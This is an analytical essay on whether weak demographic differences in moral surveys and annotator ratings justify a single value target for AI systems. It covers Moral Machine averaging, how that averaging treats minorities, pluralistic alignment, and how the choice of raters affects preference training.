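The broadest evidence comes from the World Values Survey. In *A New Way to Look at the Data*, Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018) analysed answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries on 22 measures, including moral attitudes, personal values and trust. They compared people by gender, age, education, income, country and religion, and found that two groups' answers overlapped by more than 90% on average. The survey used representative samples, so self-selection is unlikely to explain the overlap.

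### What an overlap of 92% means

Suppose scores in two groups follow bell curves of equal width, with averages 0.2 standard deviations apart (d = 0.2). The curves cross halfway between the averages. About 46% of the higher-scoring group falls below the crossing point, and 46% of the lower-scoring group falls above it. Adding the two gives the area the curves share, 92%. The general formula is 2Φ(−d/2), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x.

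| d | Overlap | Chance that a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 95% | 53% |
| 0.20 | 92% | 56% |
| 0.50 | 80% | 64% |
| 0.80 | 69% | 71% |

At d = 0.2, someone who knew only a person's score would correctly guess which of two equally large groups that person belonged to 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The difference is more noticeable at the extremes. About 3.6% of the higher-scoring group score more than two standard deviations above the lower-scoring group's average, compared with 2.3% of the lower-scoring group.

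Hanel and colleagues consider two groups more similar than different if their answers overlap by more than half and their medians are less than half the scale apart. This is a generous standard, because the overlap stays above half until Cohen's d reaches about 1.35, and psychologists already call 0.8 large. Noise also increases the overlap, and the survey measured each of ten personal values with a single question. If the answers had a reliability of 0.5, a true d of 0.30 would appear as 0.21, and a true overlap of 88% as 92%.

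Overlap is also easy to mistake for agreement. *We're all more similar than we think*, an article that appears to describe this research, reports that men and women "agreed 95 percent of the time". If the 95% is an overlap, men and women may have agreed much less often. In the earlier example of 55% of women and 45% of men, the answers overlap by 90%, but a randomly chosen woman and man disagree about half the time.

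### Raters who disagree about the same comment

When several people judge the same text, researchers can directly measure how much they agree. AI developers use such ratings to train systems that detect abusive or unsafe language, and some datasets record who gave each rating.

One of them is POPQUORN, which Pei and Jurgens (2023) describe in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*. They recruited a sample of Americans that matched the population by sex, age and race. In one task, 262 people rated 1,500 Reddit comments from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive), with about nine ratings per comment. Agreement was only 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People would probably agree more about ordinary comments, because Pei and Jurgens deliberately included many borderline ones.

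Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, estimated how much of the variation in these ratings, and in nine other datasets, the raters' characteristics could explain. The datasets covered judgments such as toxicity, irony and whether an action is socially acceptable. Some recorded attitudes as well as demographics. The characteristics explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation. (The paper's text puts the lower end at 1.4%, but its table includes a dataset at 0.5%.)

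For POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, raters' characteristics explained 2.9% of the variation and differences between the comments explained 29%, leaving about two thirds unexplained. Knowing these characteristics reduces the typical error in predicting a rating by only about 1.5%, because √(1 − 0.029) ≈ 0.985.

The two datasets on social acceptability are closest to moral surveys. Demographics explained 9.7% of the variation in one and 0.5% in the other, so even similar questions can give very different results.

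Personal characteristics do predict some answers well. In the same analysis, they explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. These characteristics included attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics. Hu and Collier suggest that political polarisation has made votes more predictable, while the hatefulness of a tweet is more open to personal interpretation.

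People agree hardly more with members of their own group than with members of other groups. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, compared pairs of raters in three datasets, using labels of offensive or not offensive. Pairs agreed 63 to 71% of the time overall, and sharing a demographic group changed that rate by at most 3.1 percentage points. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same text.

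Some of the disagreement is noise. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a review of research on rater disagreement, cites a study in which people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. In the three datasets that Wang and colleagues analysed, two people disagreed 29 to 37% of the time. The tasks differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that someone who disagrees with another rater might also give a different answer if asked again. Low agreement alone therefore doesn't prove that people have different values.

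### Does knowing a rater's group help to predict the rating?

If personal differences are stable, seeing some of a person's ratings should help a model predict the rest. If demographic groups also differ, knowing the person's group should help too. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether group information adds anything once a model has seen a rater's previous answers. The researchers used 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 Americans. Their basic model had a separate component for each rater. A second version added components shared by people of the same gender, age group, education level or sexual orientation. In a third version, they assigned raters to these groups at random.

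Predictions using the real groups were no more accurate than those using random ones. On a 100-point accuracy measure, predictions for women scored 62.23 without group information, 62.25 with their real group and 62.41 with random groups. The differences between the versions were not statistically significant for any group.

The model had already learned from about 17 ratings per person, and those ratings may have reflected whatever a rater's age or gender would have revealed. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested demographic information and individual rating histories separately. It trained a language model on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, drawn from five datasets on offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. The model received the text alone, the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education, the text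 with an ID number for the rater, or all of these together.

When the texts were new but the raters were familiar, demographic information improved predictions slightly. Each rater's ID number improved them much more, and adding demographics to the ID brought no substantial gain. When the raters were new, ID numbers could not be expected to help. Demographics could have helped if the model had learned how groups differ, but they improved predictions very little.

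The researchers then found out why demographics had helped with familiar raters. The gains were largest for people whose combination of traits was unique in the data, with no consistent gain for people with common combinations. If only one rater was a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identified her just as an ID number would.

The failure with new raters is weaker evidence that groups are alike. The safety dataset had only 104 raters, and two others had about 260 each. A model can't learn much about how age, race and education affect judgments from so few people, even if each person rates many texts.

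Cai and Zafarani (*When Does Demographic Information Help?*, 2026) used a dataset of hate-speech ratings from 11,143 raters and tested their models on raters and comments that were not in the training data. In one favourable combination of data and model, adding demographics raised the accuracy score from 64.73 to 66.01, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Shuffled demographics gave 64.54, so the gain depended on the raters' real traits. In three other combinations, the change was between −0.01 and 0.18. Demographics tended to help most when raters had largely agreed about the training comments but disagreed about the test comments. This makes sense because a rater's background can't do much to help predict ratings of a comment that everyone judges alike.

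The choice of model also matters. On POPQUORN, adding demographics changed accuracy by anything from −8.1 to +7.5 points, depending on the model.

### Age and race in the same ratings

Pei and Jurgens found clear differences between some groups in POPQUORN. Black raters scored the same comments about 0.29 points higher than white raters on the five-point scale, and people aged 60 to 64 scored them 0.31 points higher than the youngest adults. Scores did not differ significantly between men and women or between education levels.

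These differences are less certain than they look, because each person supplied about 50 ratings and the analysis did not account for some people being stricter than others. If two ratings by the same person correlate at 0.1 after controlling for which comments they rated, the true standard errors are about 2.4 times the published ones. The gap between the 60-to-64-year-olds and the youngest adults would then fall from 6.2 standard errors to 2.5, and the gap between Black and Asian raters would fall from 4.1 to 1.7, which is no longer significant.

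In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) gave each rater a separate baseline and no longer found a clear overall effect of any demographic trait. Their method is designed to shrink small and uncertain effects towards zero, so this result doesn't show that the groups agree. They still found that older raters reacted more strongly than younger ones to hateful words.

In another dataset, on hate speech, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. A comparison by age alone could miss both patterns.

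*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence of demographic differences. In each of five datasets, the demographic trait most strongly associated with ratings was age or race. The researchers also built a model that processes each text through different components depending on the rater's demographics. In the largest dataset, which covers toxic comments, it outperformed competing models for every demographic group. But the model also received each rater's individual identity, and 40% of the raters in that test had appeared in training, so demographics may not fully explain its advantage.

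### The ecological fallacy

The ecological fallacy is inferring what an individual thinks from the average of their group. Orlikowski and colleagues give the example of white raters, who may be more likely on average to label African American English as toxic, though many individual white raters are not.

A characteristic can correlate perfectly with group averages yet barely predict individual answers. Suppose support for some option rises in equal steps from 45% in the youngest of ten equal-sized age groups to 55% in the oldest. The correlation between age group and support is 1 across the ten averages but only about 0.06 across individuals, and age group explains just 0.4% of the variation in individual answers. The correlations of up to 0.67 between relational mobility and acceptance of sacrifice are also based on comparisons between countries, so they don't show how well a person's social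 circumstances predict that person's answer.

Groups can differ even when individuals are hard to predict. Wang and colleagues divide each answer into three parts: a baseline for the text, a shift for the rater's group, and a personal remainder that demographics can't explain. If the remainder has variance σ² and is independent between people, averaging the answers of n people in a group reduces its variance to σ²/n, while the group's shift stays the same.

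Suppose that 40% of people call a comment offensive, but 45% of one group do. If someone predicts 40% for a single member of that group, the five-point difference accounts for only about 1% of the expected squared error, and variation among individuals accounts for the rest. If they predict 40% for the average of 100 members, the difference accounts for about half.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they gave language models the raters' demographic profiles. For models without special training, accuracy on individual ratings stayed at about 59%. But when they averaged the predictions for each text, the squared error in the estimated share of people who called it offensive fell from 0.191 to about 0.13.

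Part of this improvement may be unrelated to differences between groups. Without profiles, the models estimated in 37% of cases that fewer than 10% of people would object to a text, when the true figure was 17% of cases. With profiles, they did so in 26 or 27% of cases. The profiles raised the models' estimates of disagreement, which would improve the overall results even if the models had little information about particular groups. When the researchers tested whether the models could identify which texts a group would judge unusually harshly or leniently, the best approach beat chance by less than four percentage points.

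### Which groupings fit the disagreement better?

Researchers can only compare the groups they have recorded. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, found 78 that reported no demographic information about raters. Age and gender each appeared in 33 datasets, political leaning in three, and experience with the subject, social media or online abuse in seven.

The most useful grouping varies with the question. *DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used the World Values Survey to test which traits best predicted people's values. In some domains, religion, income or occupation predicted them better than country did, so people who share a faith or an income level may sometimes have more in common than people from the same country. But even the best predictor can be weak. The researchers trained a language model on 11 traits, after removing cases where people with identical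 traits gave different answers. The model still chose the right answer only 48.6% of the time for people with new combinations of traits.

Political outlook was the only trait that clearly predicted overall ratings in the bail survey, but its effect on judgments of hateful language depends on the target. Maurer and colleagues cite research in which conservative raters found anti-Black statements less toxic than other raters did, but found posts in African American English more toxic. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers posts about American elections, raters further to the right were more likely to label posts "hate speech". The correlation was about 0.14, so political outlook explained only about 2% of the variation.

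Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. Maurer and colleagues split the raters in an international dataset into two random halves and analysed each separately. How much raters valued care, meaning protecting vulnerable people from harm, was the only personal characteristic that had a clear effect by itself in both halves.

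In a fourth dataset, the characteristics with the most consistent effects were whether raters were fine with seeing a particular comment and whether they thought it should be removed. These answers predict toxicity ratings well partly because asking for them is almost the same as asking for a toxicity rating. Characteristics closer to the judgment being predicted are better predictors, but they explain less about why raters made that judgment.

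Personal experience is harder to reduce to a category. In *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms*, Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues (2025) studied a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They predicted users' verdicts from other comments in which those users revealed something about themselves. Predictions were 71.4% accurate with five comments related to the conflict and 67.1% accurate with five random comments. But about 70% of all verdicts favoured the person asking, so always predicting that verdict would have been nearly as accurate as using the related comments. Selecting comments about demographics, experiences, attitudes or relationships was no more accurate than sampling from all of a user's comments.

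Researchers can also group people by their answers. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Majority Voting* for 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering hate speech, emotion and sentiment. They measured how often each pair of raters agreed on texts both had judged, then grouped the raters who agreed most, usually into about three clusters. Models trained on the clusters outperformed models trained on each rater separately. However, the researchers scored the models on how well they predicted the majority's answer and did not compare the clusters with demographic groups, so the results don't show which kind of group captures more of the disagreement.

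Comparing clusters with groups based on age, race or politics would require new answers, because clusters always fit the answers used to form them. Suppose people's scores are pure noise and follow a bell curve. Splitting people into a high-scoring half and a low-scoring half would explain 64% of the variation in those scores, but none of the variation when the same people answer again. A fair test would form clusters from some of each person's answers and then check whether they predict the rest better than those groups do. In the 2025 study by Orlikowski and colleagues, the large gains from ID numbers show that people have stable tendencies that carry over to new texts, which suggests that clusters could pass this test.

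## Does a weak group difference justify one set of values for everyone?

Developers who train an AI system on people's moral judgments have to turn many answers into a value target, meaning the preferences, principles or ratings that they train the system to follow. Weak group differences seem to make this easy. If men and women answer alike, and so do rich and poor, developers could average everyone's answers and use the result everywhere. The argument has four premises:

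1. The survey measures what the members of each group want.
2. The groups' average answers barely differ.
3. An average over everyone is therefore close to what each group would have chosen for itself.
4. A target close to what each group would have chosen treats the groups alike, so it is fair to apply it to everyone.

Self-selection, ambiguous questions and forced choices are all reasons to doubt that a survey measures what each group wants. But even if the groups really barely differ, applying their average values to everyone may not treat them equally.

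### The case for a common target

Some machines need a common rule. Pedestrians can't choose the ethics of a self-driving car that is about to hit them, and a car whose brakes have failed can't act on everyone's conflicting preferences. A rule that men and women, or young and old, support about equally has an obvious advantage over one that divides them.

Awad and colleagues hope that the Moral Machine's three strongest preferences, for sparing humans, sparing more lives and sparing young lives, can be "building blocks" for discussions of universal machine ethics, even if policymakers ultimately reject some of them. They accept that people and cultures disagree, but conclude that these disagreements "may not be fatal".

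Awad and colleagues make a more careful claim than the four-premise argument. They propose preferences that are both strong and widely shared as a starting point for discussion. Strength matters because a common rule disappoints nearly half of people if every group splits 52 to 48 on it, but few if 90% of every group supports it.

### A gap of 0.1 that settles every dispute

Suppose two groups want a car to spare whichever pedestrian scores higher, and both score pedestrians by adding up weights. Group A gives youth a weight of 0.5 and lawful crossing a weight of 0.4. Group B reverses these weights, so the groups differ by only 0.1 on each. If group A makes up 70% of the sample, the average weight is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.47 for youth and 0.43 for lawful crossing.

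| The car must choose between | Group A's scores | Group B's scores | Scores with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| a young person crossing legally and an older jaywalker | 0.9 and 0 | 0.9 and 0 | 0.90 and 0 |
| a young jaywalker and an older person crossing legally | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.47 and 0.43 |

The groups agree when the jaywalker is the older pedestrian, but they disagree when the choice is between a young jaywalker and an older, law-abiding pedestrian. In those cases, a car that uses the averaged weights always spares the young jaywalker. Group B makes up 30% of the sample, but the car never follows its preference when the groups disagree, and this would still be true if group B made up 49%.

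This matters more the more often the disputed case arises. If one crash in a hundred is disputed, group B still gets the outcome it prefers in the other 99. But nobody needs a survey to decide cases on which everyone agrees, so the choice of target matters most in the disputed ones.

The example assumes that all members of a group think alike. Suppose instead that the weights are average marginal component effects that add up. Then 55% of group A and 45% of group B would spare the young jaywalker, or 52% overall. The averaged rule goes against the preference of the other 48%. About two thirds of them are in group A, so a comparison between the groups would miss most of the people the rule goes against.

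### A rule built from 1.3 million people's choices

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a working version of such a rule from 18,254,285 Moral Machine choices by 1,303,778 people. They estimated a separate set of weights for each person, covering 23 features such as whether the potential victims were passengers, whether they were crossing legally, and how many of each type of character there were. The weights give each outcome a score, and the model assumes that people usually choose the outcome with the higher score, more reliably so when the scores are further apart. The researchers then averaged everyone's weights into one set. In an emergency, a car would use the averaged weights to score each possible outcome and choose the one with the highest score.

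The system averages the weights in advance because a car has only a split second to decide. It was intended as a last resort, for when the car has no technical way to avoid the dilemma and no law specifies what to do.

To test the averaging step, the researchers compared its decisions with a simulated vote among the individual models in 3,000 dilemmas. The two matched 98.2% of the time with two possible outcomes and 95.1% with ten. With two outcomes, the vote is an ordinary majority vote, so the test shows that averaging closely approximates majority rule, but not that it treats minorities fairly. In the example of the young jaywalker, group B would object precisely because averaging matches the majority's choice every time.

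Each person's model is also rough because it is based on only about 14 choices. In a simulation with ten features, models based on 30 choices per person identified the right winner 84.3% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out over many people. They add that later work predicted people's choices better by assuming that everyone's weights come from a common distribution. Such methods may make people look more alike than they are, as multilevel models may do with small countries.

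Less visibly, the method gives some people more influence than others. More consistent answers produce larger weights, so someone who always spares the young moves the average further than someone who usually does. Noothigattu and colleagues mention that several models could summarise the population more accurately than one. Using several might also preserve minority views, but they leave open how a car should combine the models.

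### How averaging treats a minority

In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) worked out how this kind of averaging affects a minority. They assumed two groups whose members all share their group's preferences, and cases that vary at random, with no combination of features favoured over any other.

Their analysis treats a set of weights as an arrow. In the example, the weight for youth is the distance along one axis and the weight for lawful crossing is the distance along the other. Only the arrow's direction matters, because doubling every weight changes no decision. Under the assumption about random cases, the share of cases in which two arrows lead to different decisions is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The arrows of groups A and B are 12.7 degrees apart, so the groups disagree about 7% of random cases. The minority's share of the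 disputes is:

(angle between the average and the majority) / (angle between the minority and the majority)

For group B, this is 3.8 / 12.7, or about 30%, almost exactly its share of the population.

Group B wins some disputes here, though it never prevailed in the earlier result, because the cases are different. In random cases, the age gap and the breach of the law can each be small or large. Group B wants to spare the older, law-abiding person if the difference in lawfulness is more than 0.8 times the difference in youth. For group A the threshold is 1.25, and with the averaged weights it is about 1.09. Group B therefore wins the disputes in which the ratio is between 1.09 and 1.25. When both features are yes or no, the ratio is always 1, so group A always wins.

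The next table applies the formula to a minority of 30%.

| Angle between the groups | Random cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins | All cases decided against the minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.7° | 7% | 30% | 5% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 37% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% | 73% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Feffer and colleagues emphasise that the minority always wins less than its share and that the shortfall grows with disagreement. Their formula also supports the argument for one set of values for everyone when groups differ only slightly and disputes are varied, because the shortfall is then tiny. It does not support that argument when the same dispute recurs.

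The results are worse for the minority if people answer strategically. Suppose everyone knows that a survey will set the cars' weights. Group B can pull the average its way by exaggerating, but Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always exaggerate in return and bring the average back to its own true preferences. If the groups reach an equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing its answers, the majority wins every dispute. In the example, group A would claim to care about four times as much about youth as about lawful crossing, and group B would claim to prefer sparing the old. The two exaggerations would cancel out, leaving group A's true weights. (When the groups are close to complete opposition and similar in size, no equilibrium exists.)

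Visitors to the Moral Machine probably didn't exaggerate their preferences. They had little reason to expect their answers to program a car, and if demographic groups had exaggerated in opposite directions, the results would have shown large differences between them. People would have more reason to exaggerate if a company announced that their answers would decide how its products behave.

Members of real groups disagree with each other. Feffer and colleagues say that the problems remain in that case, but their proofs don't cover it. They also consider two alternatives to averaging. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie, but with two uniform groups the majority then wins every dispute, even if everyone is honest. Under random dictatorship, the preferences of one randomly chosen person decide. Nobody gains by lying, and a 30% minority wins 30% of disputes on average.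 If cars drew a new person for each crash, even the recurring dispute over young jaywalkers would be decided in group B's favor 30% of the time. Economists have objected that this leaves too much to chance, and it would be hard to defend to the family of someone who lost the draw.

Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *The End Justifies the Mean*, propose a different kind of average. Their angular mean minimises the squared angles to people's arrows, whereas the ordinary average minimises the squared straight-line distances. With two groups, one of them a 30% minority, the angular mean lies 30% of the way from the majority's arrow to the minority's, so the minority wins 30% of random disputes however far apart the groups are. The angular mean still doesn't help group B with young jaywalkers, because it gives youth slightly more weight than lawful crossing, and a fixed rule decides identical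 cases the same way every time.

### Countries as voters

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) treated 137 countries as voters, each with 24 weights estimated from the choices of Moral Machine visitors from that country. They generated 60 sets of 100 random policies and used the weights to work out which policies each country would approve. In all 60 sets, at least one policy had the approval of every country.

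The study also tested whether majority approval protects minorities. Under its standard, a group that makes up 30% of voters should be able to block roughly the 30% of policies it likes least, provided all its members disapprove of them. Accepting every policy that a majority approved never violated this standard in the Moral Machine data.

Baharav and colleagues also used 137 sets of Moral Machine weights, probably for the same countries. The arrows for two sets were 21 degrees apart on average, and the ordinary average and the angular mean were nearly identical. Based on the published scores, even the voter who agreed least with the ordinary average did so in about 81% of random comparisons. This is the best evidence that one set of weights could suit everyone reasonably well.

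But a country's weights are already an average, so they don't show how much its people disagree. Baharav and colleagues applied the same averages to 404 people's preferences about who should receive a kidney. Two people's arrows were 57 degrees apart on average, and the ordinary average matched the preferences of the person it suited least in only about a third of comparisons. Dong and colleagues found that majority approval violated their standard of minority protection in 37 of 60 tests on kidney preferences, and in 50 of 319 cases where people had ranked AI answers to ethical questions and could mark some as unacceptable.

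The kidney result still easily met Baharav and colleagues' standard of fairness, which requires each group to agree with a percentage of the rule's comparisons at least equal to the group's percentage of the population. For one person in 404, that is only 0.25% of the comparisons. The threshold is higher for larger groups, but even comparisons on which everyone agrees count towards it.

Similarity across 24 features can also hide sharp disagreement about a few. When Baharav and colleagues kept only the two most divisive features in the Moral Machine data, the average angle rose from 21 to 80 degrees. With those two features, the ordinary average gave at least one voter only 0.4 times the agreement it was entitled to, while the angular mean gave every voter at least 1.9 times. The researchers chose these features to create disagreement, so the result doesn't show how divided the countries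 are overall. But public arguments also tend to focus on the features that divide people.

### Three alternatives to a single average

Pluralistic alignment means designing AI systems to serve people whose values differ, instead of one averaged person. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three forms of it, called Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

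A system with Overton pluralism presents the whole range of reasonable answers, such as expanding the streets widely, expanding them with exemptions, or leaving access as it is. A steerable system faithfully adopts a perspective that someone specifies, such as giving priority to people with limited mobility. A system with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, for example 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

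**Overton pluralism.** A weak group difference suggests that the same range of answers might suit men and women, but that range may still be wide. If 55% of women and 45% of men favour more car-free streets, the answer everyone receives should include both sides. Groups with equal averages can also hold different ranges of views, for instance if everyone in one group wants exemptions while the other group splits between wide expansion and none. A view's popularity also doesn't determine whether it is reasonable. Wu and Bodhwani, who reviewed work available by October 2026, found four studies that tested Overton pluralism against the views of a whole population, but none that met their criteria and tested it separately for countries or demographic groups.

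**Steerable pluralism.** A weak group difference is a reason not to steer a chatbot by demographic group. A chatbot that changed its moral advice because a user was a woman would probably exaggerate a difference that surveys find to be weak. It could still adapt to the individual, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also counts as steerable pluralism. A user who asks for advice in keeping with her faith has told the chatbot more about what she wants than her age and sex would.

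Under distributional pluralism, a system should give each answer about as often as people do. If groups have nearly the same distribution of answers, one shared distribution will fit each group about as well as its own would. The system should still match that distribution rather than always give the average or most popular answer. If 52% of people would choose one option, a system that always chooses it misrepresents the other 48%. Giving the same answer nearly every time would be accurate if 97% of every group agreed on it.

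Developers need to check each group even if a model's predictions match the overall distribution. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, where 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose an option. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second matches the overall figure of 50% but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

These alternatives suit chatbots better than cars. A car can't present several views in an emergency. If it matched the population's distribution, it would spare young jaywalkers in 52% of crashes and kill them in the rest, which amounts to random dictatorship. If owners could choose their cars' ethics, pedestrians would have no say in the choice. The case for one set of values is therefore stronger for cars, and weak group differences in car dilemmas are a poor reason to give every chatbot user the same moral advice.

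### Should the average preference decide?

Even if every group had the same preferences, whether machines should follow them would still be a moral question. In 2017, a German ethics commission issued what Awad and colleagues describe as the first official guidelines for such dilemmas. Its rules put human life above animal life, as most Moral Machine visitors did. But they prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with the visitors' strong preference for sparing the young.

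Awad and colleagues write that public preferences need not be the main basis for ethical policy, and they don't conclude that the commission was wrong. But they say that a government which gives children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a car sacrifices children. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues add that the public's preferences also differ from those of experts. A survey can't determine who is right in these disagreements.

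Agreement between groups isn't enough to justify one set of values for everyone. Rich and poor Moral Machine respondents both leaned towards sparing people of higher status. A car programmed accordingly would kill a homeless person to save an executive. The homeless person would be less safe even though both groups supported the rule, and few homeless people are likely to have taken part in the survey. Treating a set of values as fair because it is close to what each group would have chosen overlooks who bears the consequences.

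One response is to give people rights that no majority can override, such as a right not to be killed because of one's sex or income. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether gender and profession should affect who lives, and want to add ethical and legal principles to their system over time. Averaged preferences would then decide only the cases those principles leave open.

Another approach is to give strong objections more weight without making them absolute. Dong and colleagues' basic veto rule does this, but on its own it accepts options that few people want, because opponents who agree on little else can't combine to block them. In all 60 kidney tests, it accepted at least one option that fewer than half of the voters approved. The version they favour also requires majority approval. With that requirement, a 30% minority can block about 43% of options, up from 30%. The Moral Machine's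 clicks alone could not support such a rule, because they show which of two outcomes people preferred but not whether they found either one acceptable.

A target that everyone accepts today may also become outdated. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated people whose AI assistants pulled them towards their past values. These people adapted more slowly to changed conditions when the assistants updated slowly and pulled strongly. The simulation assumes that assistants have this influence, so it doesn't show how strong the effect would really be. But people's acceptance of sacrificing one person to save five has reportedly risen for decades, so developers who relied on an average from 2016 would need to check whether it was still accurate.

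## Whom should AI developers ask, if demographics predict little?

A developer with the budget to consult 1,000 people could set quotas for how many must come from each demographic group, or simply try to hear from as many people as possible. Quotas seem like poor value when group differences are weak. But people may be owed a say in how AI systems behave even if their answers match everyone else's, and small differences in feedback could still change a model trained on that feedback.

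### What quotas are worth

Demographic quotas barely improve an estimate of what people want on average. If demographics explain 2% of the variation in answers, matching a random sample to the population with quotas reduces the sampling variance by only 2%, because it removes only the error from drawing too many members of one group by chance. A sample of 1,000 with quotas is then about as precise as a sample of 1,020 without them. On this reasoning, developers should spend their money on recruiting more participants, collecting more answers from each, and asking for the reasons behind those answers. People's past ratings also predict their judgments of new texts much better than their demographics do.

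But developers need to know more than the average view. A group that makes up 2% of the population will supply about 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen participants. If half of those 20 object to something, the margin of error is 22 percentage points. Earlier surveys can't rule out that the group has an unusual view on a new question, because group differences depend on the question. In Lima and colleagues' bail study, white and non-white Americans differed clearly only over the algorithm that favoured disadvantaged groups.

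### Representation as fair procedure

A separate argument for representation doesn't depend on how much groups differ. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who holds that the central challenge is to find a fair process for deciding whose values count. They also cite Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who argue that AI safety lacks legitimacy because a demographically narrow set of people shapes it.

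If only men could vote, women would have a complaint even if they would have elected the same government. Similarly, a survey that finds no difference between men and women doesn't justify consulting only men.

This argument rules out excluding a group, but it doesn't obviously require quotas. A lottery that gives everyone the same chance of being consulted is also fair, even if it sometimes draws few members of a small group. Quotas matter more when recruitment doesn't give everyone that chance. Ali and colleagues tried to balance the participants they recruited online, yet only 19% described themselves as conservative or rather conservative, and 4% were over 60. Even if a quota is met, participants have no mandate to speak for their group, since nobody elected them.

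### Training models on different groups' feedback

Ali and colleagues tested whether the choice of raters changes a model. Their 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany each read five chatbot responses to prompts about gender. They rated each response on toxicity, stereotypical bias, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The researchers generated the responses with a model that had no safety filters, and sometimes told it to answer in a role, such as an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy.

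The abstract reports that men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did, which is a difference in odds. If half of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would agree. This is a standardised difference of about 0.1, close to the Moral Machine's gender gap. If half of liberals found a response emotionally aware, about 56% of conservatives would. If half of white participants did, about 59% of Black participants would. If half of the youngest adults found a response helpful, about 37% of people in their fifties would.

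Seven of 70 demographic coefficients were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce three or four. At least three remained significant after correction for the number of tests: men saw less stereotyping than women, Black participants saw more sensitivity than white participants, and people in their fifties found responses less helpful. None of the five differences between Germans and Americans was significant. Agreement about toxicity was limited even within groups, at between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

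The researchers then trained seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They mainly used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour responses that raters scored higher over those they scored lower. To compare groups, they trained one version of each model on women's toxicity ratings and another on the same number of men's. They did the same with emotional awareness ratings from liberals and conservatives, and from white and Black participants. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

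| Training data compared | Difference between the resulting models |
|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | toxicity 0.035 lower with women's |
| White or Black participants' ratings | emotional awareness 0.046 higher with white participants' |
| Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | emotional awareness 0.049 higher with liberals' |
| Five-point or yes-or-no scale | toxicity 0.044 lower with five points |
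| All ratings or their average | toxicity 0.013 lower with all ratings |
| All ratings or the majority's rating | toxicity 0.084 lower with all ratings |
| All ratings or only unanimous ones | toxicity 0.203 lower with all ratings |

Changing the raters' sex therefore affected toxicity slightly less than changing the rating scale did, and less than half as much as using the majority's rating instead of everyone's. For comparison, training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 relative to the untrained models. A developer who balances the sexes but then takes a majority vote may be controlling the less important choice.

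The choice of raters determines whose judgments the model learns, while the other choices mostly determine how effectively it learns them. Learning them more effectively doesn't make the procedure fairer, because a method could be very good at reducing toxicity as one group defines it.

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters contains useful information that majority voting suppresses, but their results support a narrower claim. Averaging also discards the disagreement, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting may have done badly because each response had only about three raters choosing among five options. Three raters will often give three different answers, and the researchers broke ties at random. Using the majority's rating lowered toxicity by 0.158, hardly more than the 0.146 from using one rater's answer.

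### Why average ratings do not predict the trained model

Conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the responses than liberal and white participants did, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower on it. This may be partly because the training method uses which response in a pair was rated higher. If one group rates every response a point higher than another group does, both groups still prefer the same response in every pair, so training on either group's comparisons should produce the same model. But if the groups have identical average ratings and rank the responses in opposite orders, their ratings would train models to behave in opposite ways. A small difference in average ratings therefore doesn't guarantee a small effect on the model.

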